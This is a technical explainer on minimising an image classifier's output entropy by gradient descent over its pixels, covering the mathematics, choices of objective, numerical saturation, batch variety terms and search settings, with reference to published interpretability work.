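# Minimising a classifier's entropy over its input: how the images are made and what they show about decision regions

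## Classifier confidence, entropy and searching over inputs

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, using images that people have already labelled. The weights normally stay fixed after training. Input optimisation also keeps them fixed, but adjusts the image. A researcher starts from an arbitrary picture, often random noise, and changes its pixels in small steps until the classifier's output has some chosen property.

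A classifier outputs a probability for each label. The entropy of these probabilities is high when they are spread out across the labels and close to zero when one label has nearly all the probability. Adjusting an image to minimise entropy usually produces one that the classifier labels with near certainty. This search is untargeted because the researcher does not choose the label beforehand, whereas a targeted search raises the score or probability of one chosen class. Researchers can use either search to examine how a classifier treats the enormous range of possible inputs that did not come from a camera.

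### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 3,072 in total. Lecture slides from Stanford CS231n (2025) use this size to introduce a classifier that turns 3,072 numbers into 10 class scores. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, each image is a point in a space with 784 or 3,072 dimensions, and a small change to the pixels is a short move in that space. With 256 levels per value, there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of this size. Nearly all of them look like static, but the classifier assigns a label to every one.

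The raw scores are the logits, one for each class. The softmax function converts them into positive probabilities that sum to one. If z_k is the logit of class k, its probability is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, because only the differences between logits matter. The class with the largest logit is the predicted label, and its probability is the classifier's confidence.

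Confidence ignores how the rest of the probability is divided. Predictive entropy takes all of it into account:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k,

measured in nats when the logarithm is the natural one. A ten-class classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has an entropy of ln 10, about 2.30 nats, the highest value possible with ten classes. At 99% confidence the entropy is about 0.078 nats if the other nine classes share the last 1% equally, and about 0.056 if a single rival has all of it. In the equal case the top logit leads the others by about 6.8. Exact zero would take an infinite lead, so a search can approach it without arriving.

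Low entropy guarantees high confidence. The entropy H is the average of −ln p over the classes, weighted by p. Since −ln p is smallest for the most probable class, the confidence, which is that class's probability, is always at least e^(−H). An image with an entropy of 0.01 nats therefore has a confidence of at least 99%.

Away from the extremes, two predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. If two of ten classes tie at 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one class has 50% and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.79 nats, even though this prediction has a clear winner and the first does not. *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists another measure alongside confidence and entropy, the margin between the two largest probabilities, which is zero when they tie. For some purposes, the choice of measure hardly matters. *Asymmetric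 Duos* (2025), which pairs a large network with a small one to improve uncertainty estimates, reports no meaningful difference in its main results when entropy replaces a confidence-based measure. A search over inputs is a different use, because it follows the measure step by step through all its intermediate values.

### What certainty does and does not mean

A classifier with 99% confidence in a prediction does not necessarily have a 99% chance of being right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier calibrated when its confidence matches its chance of being right, so that about 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network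 was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

Even a calibrated classifier's confidence may not be reliable on synthetic images, because calibration is defined for inputs drawn from the same source as the test data, and an image built by adjusting pixels does not come from that source. According to *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), a softmax layer by itself can learn to be less confident where classes overlap, but does not become less confident as inputs move far from the training data. The entropy here is that of the class probabilities the network computes for one input. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (2018) warns against confusing it with the entropy of the true distribution of images and labels.

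An example in Fleuret's course notes, *Optimizing inputs*, shows that a classifier can be more certain about an implausible input than a plausible one, even when its probabilities are right. Under a simple statistical model of men's and women's heights, a person three metres tall is more certain to be a man than a person two metres tall, even though almost no man is three metres tall. Searching for the height most confidently classified as male would therefore lead to an implausibly tall person.

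### Regions and boundaries

A classifier assigns a label to every point in image space, which divides the space into decision regions. The decision region of a class is the set of inputs for which it is the top label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, define the boundary between two neighbouring classes as the set of points where their scores are equal. Requiring equal scores removes one dimension, so in the space of 28 by 28 digits the boundary is a surface of 783 dimensions. A tie is part of the decision boundary only if no third class scores higher. The high-confidence region of a class is the part of its decision region where the confidence exceeds a stated threshold, such as 99%.

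In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) define decision regions over every array of real numbers of the right size, including arrays that do not look like natural images and arrays with values outside the usual range of pixel brightness.

For illustration, suppose an image has only two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Every possible image is then a point in a square, with the first pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. A toy classifier assigns an image to class A if the first pixel is brighter and to class B otherwise. Its logit for A exceeds its logit for B by four times the difference in brightness (first pixel minus second). The decision boundary is the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, with region A below it and region B above.

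If we plot entropy as height above the square, a ridge runs along the diagonal at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the surface slopes down on both sides to 0.09 nats at the bottom right and top left corners. A search that starts at (0.6, 0.5), just inside A, begins at a height of 0.67 and moves down to the corner (1, 0), where the classifier gives A a probability of 98%. A search from (0.5, 0.6) ends in the opposite corner with the label B, so the starting image alone decided the class. If every training image of class A had been near (0.7, 0.4), the search would still have moved past them, because the slope continues to the edge of the square.

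Real networks have curved boundaries and thousands of input dimensions, so nobody can draw their decision regions in full. Researchers draw two-dimensional slices instead. They choose two directions through an image, compute the label at each point of the plane those directions span, and colour the plane by label. In one of the slices Fawzi and colleagues published for a network trained on photographs, the straight line between two images with the same label crossed four other regions.

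### How to search over pixels

The downhill direction is obvious in the toy square, but finding it in 3,072 dimensions takes calculus. Training a neural network already uses a suitable algorithm, backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It starts at the output and applies the chain rule backwards, one layer at a time. The same calculation can continue past the first layer to the pixels because, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) notes, neural networks are generally differentiable with respect to their inputs. The result is the input gradient, a list of derivatives with one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the output quantity would change if that value alone rose slightly and everything else, including the weights, stayed fixed.

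To use the gradient, one takes a small step and then computes it again, since it is accurate only near the current image. The basic loop for entropy is short:

1. Load a trained classifier and freeze its weights.
2. Create a starting image and mark its pixel values as the variables to adjust.
3. Run the image through the network to get logits, apply softmax and compute H.
4. Backpropagate from H to the pixels to get the input gradient.
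5. Move every pixel value a small distance against its gradient entry: x_new = x − ε ∇H(x), where ε is the step size.
6. Return to step 3 until H falls below a chosen threshold or the allotted steps run out. The last image is the endpoint.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the same update, but with a plus sign and the activation of a chosen unit in place of H, because they maximise the activation instead of minimising entropy. They also point out that this is very similar to training, except that training holds the image fixed and changes the weights.

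Fleuret's notes include a complete targeted example in about fifteen lines of code. It loads VGG16, a standard network for photographs, and fills a 224 by 224 colour image with faint random noise, giving it 150,528 values to adjust. It then takes 250 steps to raise the logit for "paper towel" while keeping a penalty on fine detail low. Replacing the paper towel term with the formula for H would turn this into an entropy search, with the rest of the loop unchanged.

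### Minimising entropy over the weights instead

The term "entropy minimisation" usually refers to a different procedure, which adjusts the classifier's weights and keeps the images fixed. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, used it to train classifiers when only some of the examples have labels. Their objective rewards correct predictions on the labelled examples and subtracts λ times the entropy on the unlabelled ones, so training favours weights that make the classifier confident about the unlabelled examples.

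In the picture of the square, the unlabelled examples are dots, and dots near the diagonal have high entropy. Training can lower their entropy by shifting the boundary away from them, and with suitable regularisation (a penalty that keeps the classifier from changing too abruptly) the boundary tends to settle where examples are sparse. Input optimisation lowers entropy by keeping the boundary fixed and moving a dot away from it.

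Grandvalet and Bengio found that the method helps when classes form separate clusters. In simulations with 50-dimensional data from two such clusters, the average error was 14.1%, against 14.9% for the same kind of classifier trained without the unlabelled examples and 10.4% for one trained with every example labelled. When they made the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster, the unlabelled examples hardly helped, and the procedure for choosing λ set it close to zero.

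We can't infer from this where an input search will end. Even when a decision boundary lies in a sparse area, away from the data, nothing comparable keeps an image close to the data as the search changes it. Grandvalet and Bengio's criterion measures entropy only at the training examples, and they caution that it becomes a poor guide if the classifier changes sharply between those examples. An input search can pass through the regions between them.

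### Early input optimisation

The idea of computing the input that most activates a unit is older than deep image classifiers. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) cites 2005 work by Berkes and Wiskott on optimal stimuli. For deep networks, the usual starting point is *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues. They wanted to know what individual units inside a network respond to, and named their method activation maximisation. They started from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly stepped along the gradient of one unit's activation, rescaling the image after each step to the average norm (overall magnitude) of the training examples. They stopped when the activation no longer rose by much.

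The networks were small and trained without labels on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. For some third-layer units trained on digits, the search produced digit-like shapes. With 20 by 20 pixel patches, the search no longer converged to a single optimum, and the researchers doubted that larger images would be as simple.

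*Building high-level features* applied the method to a much larger network, also trained without labels. The network had no class outputs, so the researchers needed a separate set of labelled pictures to find a unit that responded to faces. They then searched for the input of fixed norm that activated this unit most, which produced a recognisable face.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, removed that obstacle by using a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Each class had its own output, so they could choose one. They started from an image of zeros, raised the chosen class's logit while penalising large pixel values, and added the average training image at the end. The pictures showed identifiable features of the class, often several aspects of it at once. As far as they knew, nobody had applied the method to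 classifiers of this kind before.

All three studies used targeted searches, as did most later work. The units in the first two were not class outputs, so their activations do not directly measure predictive entropy. The class logit in the third is more closely related to entropy, but a high logit produces low entropy only if it is well above the other 999.

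## Choosing the quantity to minimise

An input search needs a quantity to minimise or maximise, and entropy is one option. Simonyan and colleagues used a single logit. Other researchers have used the probability of a chosen class, its logarithm, or the probability of whichever class is currently most probable. A search on any of these can end at an image that the model classifies with 99.9% confidence. But their gradients with respect to the logits differ, so searches from the same starting noise can follow different paths and end at different labels.

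The chain rule splits the input gradient into two factors:

∇H(x) = Σ_j (∂H/∂z_j) ∇z_j(x).

The factor ∇z_j(x) describes how the pixels affect logit j, and it stays the same whichever quantity we minimise. The factor ∂H/∂z_j does depend on that choice, but it involves only the class probabilities, so we can work it out by hand.

### The gradient of entropy

Under softmax, a small increase in logit j raises p_j at the rate p_j(1 − p_j) and lowers every other probability p_i at the rate p_i p_j. Differentiating H and substituting these rates gives

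∂H/∂z_j = −p_j(ln p_j + 1) + p_j Σ_i p_i(ln p_i + 1).

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, because the probabilities add up to one and Σ p ln p is −H. The ones then cancel, leaving

∂H/∂z_j = −p_j(ln p_j + H).

*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same derivation for a classifier and notes that the gradient acts on all the classes, not just the most probable ones. *STARE* (2026), a paper on training language models, writes the result in terms of surprisal, −ln p_j. Entropy is the average surprisal, so descent raises the logits of classes with below-average surprisal and lowers the others.

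Descent raises logit j exactly when p_j is greater than e^(−H). A uniform prediction over n classes has an entropy of ln n, so we can read e^H as the effective number of classes the prediction is spread over. Descent therefore raises the logit of any class whose probability is greater than one divided by that number.

If three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.030 nats, which corresponds to 2.8 effective classes and a threshold of 0.357. The gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.168, +0.052, +0.116). Descent moves against the gradient, so the leading logit rises and the other two fall. The entries sum to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the entropy unchanged.

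More than one class can be above the threshold. Suppose that, of ten classes, two have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.36 and the other eight have 0.03 each. The entropy is 1.576 and the threshold is 0.207, so descent raises both leading logits, with gradient entries of −0.264 and −0.200. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) describes entropy minimisation as increasing the probability of the most confident class and reducing the combined probability of the rest. The combined probability does fall in this example, but the runner-up's own probability rises at first. The runner-up eventually drops below the threshold because the leader's logit rises faster and the threshold goes up as the entropy falls.

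A class's probability can fall even as its logit rises, because other logits may be rising faster. Class j gains probability only if p_j(ln p_j + H) exceeds the probability-weighted average of the same expression over all classes. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) shows that this average is never negative, so a class just above the threshold can lose probability.

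The threshold rule also assumes that we can move each logit separately, but in a pixel search all the logits depend on the same pixels. If two dog breeds respond to similar textures, a change that raises one breed's logit will probably raise the other's too, even if only one of those increases would lower the entropy.

### Where the gradient vanishes

The entropy gradient is zero when every class has a probability of either zero or e^(−H), so all classes with nonzero probability must be tied. If only one class has nonzero probability, the search has reached its goal. If all classes are tied, the prediction is uniform and the entropy is at its maximum. The gradient is also zero between these extremes, when k classes have probability 1/k each and the rest have zero, because the entropy is then ln k and e^(−H) is 1/k.

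A run that lands exactly on such a tie stalls there. In the two-pixel example, a search that starts on the diagonal never leaves it. In practice, the starting noise nearly always favours some class slightly, and descent amplifies the difference, though slowly at first.

How slowly depends on the number of classes. Suppose one class has probability p, the others share the rest equally, and its logit exceeds each of theirs by m. By the formula above, the gradient entry for the leading logit then has size p(1 − p)m. For comparison, a targeted search usually minimises the cross-entropy, −ln p_c, where c is the chosen class. The gradient entry for the chosen logit then has size 1 − p_c.

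With 1,000 classes, a uniform prediction gives each a probability of 0.001. If one class has reached 0.002, its lead m is about 0.69 and the entropy pull is 0.0014. Targeted cross-entropy has a pull of 0.998 on the same logit, about 720 times larger. The table extends the comparison to nearly certain predictions.

| Probability of the leading class | Entropy pull | Targeted cross-entropy pull |
|---|---|---|
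| 0.001 (uniform) | 0 | 0.999 |
| 0.002 | 0.0014 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |

The entropy pull overtakes the cross-entropy pull once p passes about 0.18, and it peaks near 0.57. Near certainty, the factor 1 − p takes both pulls towards zero, but the entropy pull stays larger because the lead m keeps growing. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) reports a later peak for two classes, at probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) plots the curve for ten classes and also finds that the pull falls towards zero at both ends.

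Both of these papers concern adjusting a network's weights, where a fading gradient is especially harmful. Each update depends on many images, so those with confident predictions lose influence to those with uncertain ones. A search on a single image has no such competition, so a weak gradient mostly slows the search. Optimisers that rescale small gradients can recover much of the lost speed, but they don't help when the gradient is exactly zero.

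### Targeted objectives

A researcher who wants a particular class can maximise its probability p_c, the logarithm of that probability, or its logit. At any given image, the gradients of p_c and ln p_c point in the same direction, because ln p_c is an increasing function of p_c, but they differ in size, which can matter. When p_c is 0.002, the derivative of p_c with respect to the class's logit is about 0.002, almost as small as that of the entropy, while the derivative of ln p_c is 0.998.

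Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw logit rather than the probability because a search can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, without adding anything to the image that belongs to the class itself. In the example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gradient of −ln p for the leading class with respect to the logits is (−0.5, +0.3, +0.2), so minimising it rewards lowering the rivals' logits as much as raising the leader's. Maximising the logit rewards only raising the chosen class's score. They also tried maximising the probability and found that the results "were not visually prominent", though they gave no measurements. *Feature Visualization* describes logits as the evidence for each class, and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given the evidence.

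Since a high logit does not by itself mean high confidence, the researcher has to check the confidence of the endpoint separately.

A blog post, *Classifiers as generators*, takes the case against probabilities further. It starts from the identity

−ln p_c = −z_c + ln Σ_j exp(z_j).

The last term, the log-sum-exp, is a smoothed version of the largest logit. The post treats it as an estimate of how plausible the image is under the training data. If that is right, minimising −ln p_c favours less realistic images, so the post proposes reversing the sign of the log-sum-exp. For a classifier of handwritten digits, minimising the ordinary loss produced an unrecognisable image that the classifier labelled a zero with 99.9% certainty, while reversing the sign produced a somewhat recognisable zero.

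The same objection would apply to entropy, because minimising it also pushes down that log-sum-exp. Ma and colleagues split entropy into −Σ_k p_k z_k, which rewards large logits on probable classes, and the log-sum-exp, which penalises them.

Whether the log-sum-exp measures realism depends on the classifier. It does if each logit is minus the squared distance from the input to the centre of a class. The log-sum-exp is then (up to a constant) the log-likelihood of the input under a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, so a higher value means a more plausible input. *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* describes an early method for training on unlabelled data that rests on this case. The error signal at a softmax layer is normally the output minus the target. The method gives each input a "phantom" target equal to twice the network's output, which makes the error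 minus the output. Each training step therefore pushes up every logit in proportion to its class's probability, which is the same as gradient ascent on the log-sum-exp.

With two class centres at −1 and +1 on a line, the logits differ by 4x, so entropy keeps falling as x moves outwards, as in Fleuret's example of the three-metre man. The log-sum-exp, however, is highest at about ±0.96, close to the centres.

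Bridle and colleagues warn that this equivalence holds only under severe conditions. It fails if the clusters can change shape during training, or if a linear transformation comes before them, and a deep image classifier has many such transformations. Ordinary training also depends only on differences between logits, so it does not fix their overall level, which the log-sum-exp reflects. The recognisable zero is a single case, on a simple dataset, in which reversing the sign helped, so it does not establish that the logits of a typical classifier measure realism.

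### Untargeted alternatives to entropy

The simplest untargeted alternative is to minimise −ln p for the class that currently has the highest probability. This is in effect a targeted search that picks its target again at every step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, call this quantity the one-hot loss because minimising it pushes the output towards a probability of one for a single class and zero for the others. They used it to train a network that generates images for teaching a smaller classifier.

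The one-hot loss differs most from entropy when the top classes are close. In the ten-class example with top probabilities of 0.40 and 0.36, entropy descent raises the runner-up's logit, while the one-hot loss lowers it because its gradient with respect to that logit is +0.36. The one-hot loss also can't stall at a uniform prediction, since the code always picks one class as the highest. But a tiny difference between probabilities, or even the order in which the classes are listed, can decide which way the search goes.

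Mummadi and colleagues wanted an objective whose gradient does not fade as the classifier becomes certain. Their hard likelihood ratio loss is

L = −ln(p_top / (1 − p_top)),

where p_top is the highest class probability. Its gradient on the top logit is −1 at any confidence. A soft version averages the same kind of ratio over all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. It gives weaker pushes when the prediction is unclear and approaches the hard version near certainty. At a uniform prediction, its gradient is zero, as with entropy.

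Neither loss has a minimum, so a search could enlarge the logits forever. Mummadi and colleagues prevented this by freezing the top layers of their networks. A pixel search already keeps the weights frozen, so it needs limits on the image or a stopping rule instead. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists likelihood ratios as a way to avoid vanishing gradients but adds that they are only as good as the confidence measure they rely on.

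The next table gives the gradient of each objective for the three-class example, with the first class as the target where one is needed.

| Quantity minimised | Gradient at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | (−0.168, +0.052, +0.116) | Any certain label will do, and close rivals should stay in play for a while |
| −ln p of a chosen class | (−0.5, +0.3, +0.2) | The image must have high confidence in a particular class |
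| Minus a chosen logit | (−1, 0, 0) | The aim is to see what raises a class's score |
| −ln of the top probability (one-hot) | (−0.5, +0.3, +0.2) | Any label will do, and the search should commit quickly |
| Hard likelihood ratio | (−1, +0.6, +0.4) | The search should continue at full strength past high confidence |
| Soft likelihood ratio | (−0.426, +0.170, +0.257) | As above, but with weaker pushes while the prediction is unclear |

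The hard likelihood ratio, the one-hot loss and targeted cross-entropy have gradients in the same direction here, because each depends only on the probability of the first class. In a search on one image with no other terms, the choice between them mainly affects speed, as long as that class remains the most probable. The size of the gradient matters more if the researcher adds a penalty to keep the image natural-looking, because it then determines the penalty's relative weight.

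Mummadi and colleagues adapted the weights of a ResNet50, a standard network for photographs, to pictures with severe artificial noise. After five passes through the data, its accuracy was 41.4% with the hard likelihood ratio and 34.0% with entropy, when both included a term for variety (discussed below). They attribute the advantage to letting confident images count for more in a shared update. A single-image search has no such update, so the result doesn't suggest that likelihood ratios lead to better images.

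Entropy has the practical advantage of needing no label, since it depends only on the classifier's predictions. *Tent* (2020), a method for adapting trained classifiers to new data, uses it for this reason. This also makes entropy a natural choice for a pixel search that studies which labels different starting points lead to. If the study needs one image for every class, choosing the target classes is simpler.

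### Saturated probabilities and limited precision

Computers store probabilities with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the other classes' combined probability falls below about 3 × 10^(−8). With two classes, this happens when the top logit exceeds the other by about 17. With 1,000 classes, the lead must be about 24 if the other 999 are equally probable. Increasing the lead further doesn't change the reported confidence.

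In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) changed the pixels of an arctic fox photograph to raise the logit for "radio", keeping every pixel value between 0 and 255. They produced three images that a ResNet-50 labelled "radio" with confidence 1, with top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among genuine images in the validation set, the highest logit for any class was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. Restricting the pixels to valid values therefore did not keep the logits near their natural range.

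They also raised two logits together. The two classes then shared nearly all the probability, and the confidence stayed between 0.5 and 1 even as both logits became extremely large. If the two logits were exactly equal, the entropy would be ln 2 and its gradient zero. An image's entropy can therefore indicate uncertainty even when two of its logits are far larger than those of any photograph.

Continuing to optimise past saturation can affect whether an image fools other networks. Ozbulak and colleagues made 2,000 such images with VGG-16 and tested whether they also fooled ResNet-50. The confidence on VGG-16 reached 100% almost immediately, but the images fooled ResNet-50 more often as the optimisation went on. Two endpoints with zero recorded entropy can therefore behave quite differently, so a study that compares endpoints should also record the top logit and its lead over the runner-up.

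Some numerical problems come from how the code computes the entropy. If a probability rounds to zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and their product is undefined, which can ruin the whole gradient. The usual fix is to compute ln p_j directly as z_j minus the log-sum-exp, which stays finite. This prevents the error but doesn't restore the strength of the gradient.

Ma and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature, τ, before softmax to keep the gradient larger at high confidence. They do this only in the part of the entropy that rewards large logits. If a pixel search applied a temperature of 5 to the whole formula, a logit lead of 20 would become a lead of 4, well short of saturation. The top label would stay the same, but the search would be measuring the entropy of the softened probabilities, so the researcher would have to recompute the ordinary entropy before reporting it.

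### Keeping a batch of searches varied

A researcher may run a hundred untargeted searches from different noise images and find that most end at the same few labels. The objective doesn't discourage this, because each search minimises only its own entropy, and the total can be zero whether all hundred images share one label or are split evenly among ten. Images drawn from the same noise also tend to get similar predictions, so the same classes often start with the highest probability, and entropy descent raises it further.

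Ma and colleagues describe a related problem, easy-class bias, in which a classifier whose weights are adjusted by entropy minimisation drifts towards predicting a few dominant classes for everything. In experiments by Mummadi and colleagues, accuracy on low-contrast photographs without a variety term was 27.5% after one pass through the data, but only 1.3% after five. With a variety term and frozen top layers, accuracy was still 24.1% after five passes. All the images share the weights being adjusted, so one bad update affects every prediction. Separate pixel searches can't influence each other like this, so any concentration on a few labels comes from the starting images and the fixed classifier.

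The standard correction rewards variety across the batch. Let p̄ be the average of the predicted probabilities over all the images. The researcher minimises

(average of H(p_i) over the images) − λH(p̄),

where p_i is the prediction for image i and λ sets the weight of the variety term. Ten images that all have the same certain label score zero on both parts. If each has a different certain label, the average entropy is still zero, but H(p̄) is ln 10, or 2.30, and the objective is lower.

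This idea goes back at least to Bridle and colleagues, who proposed it for training classifiers without labels. Unlike the alternative, phantom targets, it did not depend on the form of the classifier. They called the two requirements "firm" and "fair", meaning that each output should be decisive and that the classes should be used equally. With λ = 1, the objective is minus the mutual information between input and label, which measures how much the label reveals about the input. The Inception Score, a common measure of the quality of generated images, is the exponential of the same mutual information.

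The variety term changes which class each image moves towards. With λ = 1, and leaving out a constant factor for the batch size, the gradient on image i's logit for class j is

−p_ij [ln(p_ij / p̄_j) − D_i],

where p_ij is the image's probability for class j and D_i is the average of ln(p_ik / p̄_k) over all classes k, weighted by p_ik. Descent now favours the classes that are unusually probable for this image compared with the rest of the batch. Suppose the image has probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the batch average is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Entropy alone would raise the first class. The combined gradient is (+0.106, −0.112, +0.006), so descent raises the second class instead.

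The formula also shows two ways the correction can fail. If all the starting images have identical predictions, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the starting images have to differ. A class with almost no probability gets almost no gradient, so the term can't fix a batch that has already collapsed and has to be in the objective from the beginning.

Springenberg (2015), in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks*, used the same pair of terms to generate images. A generator network turns random numbers into images, and training adjusts it so that the classifier is certain about each image but uses all the classes equally overall. The classifier trains at the same time to be certain about real images and uncertain about generated ones. If the generator finds a meaningless pattern that produces certainty, training can change the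 classifier to remove the effect. A pixel search on a frozen classifier can exploit such a pattern indefinitely, because the classifier never changes. The recognisable digits from Springenberg's generator are therefore weak evidence of what a search on an ordinary classifier would produce.

Batch size limits how well the variety term works. Springenberg used batches of 100 with at most about ten classes in mind, and cautioned that a batch average becomes a poor estimate when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes and a batch of 64, even if every prediction is certain and has a different label, only 64 labels are covered, so H(p̄) can reach at most 4.16 nats of a possible 6.91. Mummadi and colleagues used batches of 64 and kept a running average, weighted 10% to the new batch and 90% to the history. Someone running pixel searches could do the same across successive batches to discourage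 later ones from repeating earlier labels.

Variety and certainty together don't guarantee meaningful images. Bridle and colleagues warned that a flexible classifier can satisfy both requirements by dividing the data into equal but arbitrary groups. In Springenberg's early experiments with handwritten digits, a classifier could form ten neat groups by using two or three of them for common noise patterns and merging several real digits. In a pixel search the classes are fixed in advance, but a batch that includes every label may still consist entirely of noise.

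The variety term also makes the endpoints harder to interpret, because the label each search reaches then depends on the other images in the batch as well as on the classifier, the starting image and the search settings. The proportion of searches ending at each label partly reflects the requirement that labels be used equally, so a researcher who wants to know how often random starts lead to each class should leave the term out.

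## Running the search: starting image, optimiser and stopping rule

After choosing an objective, a researcher has to decide which image to start from, how to use each gradient to change the pixels, and when to stop. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) lists the learning rate (the step size) and the maximum number of updates as choices that any such search requires. These settings affect the result because gradient methods search for a local optimum, an image that no small change improves, and a classifier can have many.

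An entropy search can use the starting images and optimisers from published targeted searches, but not always their step sizes, because the entropy gradient is much smaller near a uniform prediction.

### The starting image

Random noise is the usual starting image, but its strength varies widely. A course notebook from the University of Toronto adds 0.5 to standard normal noise and clips the result to between 0 and 1, which leaves about 62% of the values at exactly 0 or 1. Fleuret uses noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A blog post, *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, draws every value between 0.50 and 0.54, which is almost flat grey, and reports that this gives more stable gradients. Any noise that the search doesn't remove stays in the final image, so starting with faint noise makes it easier to see what the search added.

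A flat starting image is easy to reproduce, but it gives only one final image for each choice of settings. One alternative is to start from the average training image with a little noise added. The image of zeros that Simonyan and colleagues used was this average without noise, because they had centred their training data on zero. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, added noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, or one brightness level. Different draws of this noise led to visibly different images for the same class.

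Starting from a photograph changes the experiment, because the classifier may already be confident about the image. Nguyen and colleagues found that AlexNet, an early deep classifier, had a median confidence of 86.7% on photographs it labelled correctly. Entropy descent from such an image will usually make the classifier more confident in the label it already assigns. A targeted search can instead move the image towards another label. In the blog post, a search for "tulip" added a base and stalk to a light patch in a picture of sunflowers.

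Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, steered the search by choosing its starting image. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters and averaged 15 images from the centre of each. With the same objective and penalties, searches from these averages produced red, yellow and green peppers for the class "bell pepper". When they started from a blend of two training images, the search usually rebuilt one type or the other rather than a hybrid. Searches that started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper ended with whole peppers. One of their hypotheses is that whole peppers have a larger basin of attraction (the set of starting images that lead to the same kind of endpoint) because they are more common.

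Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, seem to disagree, since they found no effect of drawing their starting images from different distributions. But they measured how high the probability of a fixed target class could go when the search was confined to a random slice of image space. The starting image may barely affect whether a search can reach a chosen class and still determine which picture appears, or which class a search with no target reaches.

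### Turning a gradient into a step

A classifier with two input pixels is enough to compare the main update rules. Let the pixels x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and let the logits of three classes be x1, x2 and −x1 − x2. At (0.2, 0.1) the probabilities are (0.398, 0.360, 0.242) and the entropy is 1.078 nats. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the logits is about (−0.062, −0.020, +0.083). Raising a pixel raises its own logit and lowers the third by the same amount, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is (−0.062 − 0.083, −0.020 − 0.083), or about (−0.145, −0.103).

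With a step size of 1, plain gradient descent moves the image to about (0.345, 0.203). Each pixel changes in proportion to its entry in the gradient, so pixels with large entries change most and the rest barely change. If the whole gradient is small, the image changes slowly. In the blog post's first attempt, the author multiplied the gradient by 10,000 at each of 1,000 steps. A later attempt, with a different network and a logit objective, used a multiplier of 0.15.

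Normalised descent divides the gradient by a measure of its overall size, so a weak gradient no longer slows the search, but the gradient is still uneven across pixels. The size of each step depends on the measure used. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) takes 20 steps of 0.1 after dividing the gradient by its Euclidean length. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a beginner's project, takes 10 steps of 0.1 after dividing by the standard deviation of the gradient's entries. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each step changes a typical value by 0.00026 under the first rule and by 0.1 under the second, about 390 times as much.

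Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves every pixel by the same amount. From (0.2, 0.1), a sign step of 0.1 leads to (0.3, 0.2), so the difference between the pixels stays at 0.1, whereas the plain step widened it to 0.14. In a large image, weak gradients in the background therefore change pixels as much as strong gradients on an object do, which tends to spread a fine pattern over the whole image.

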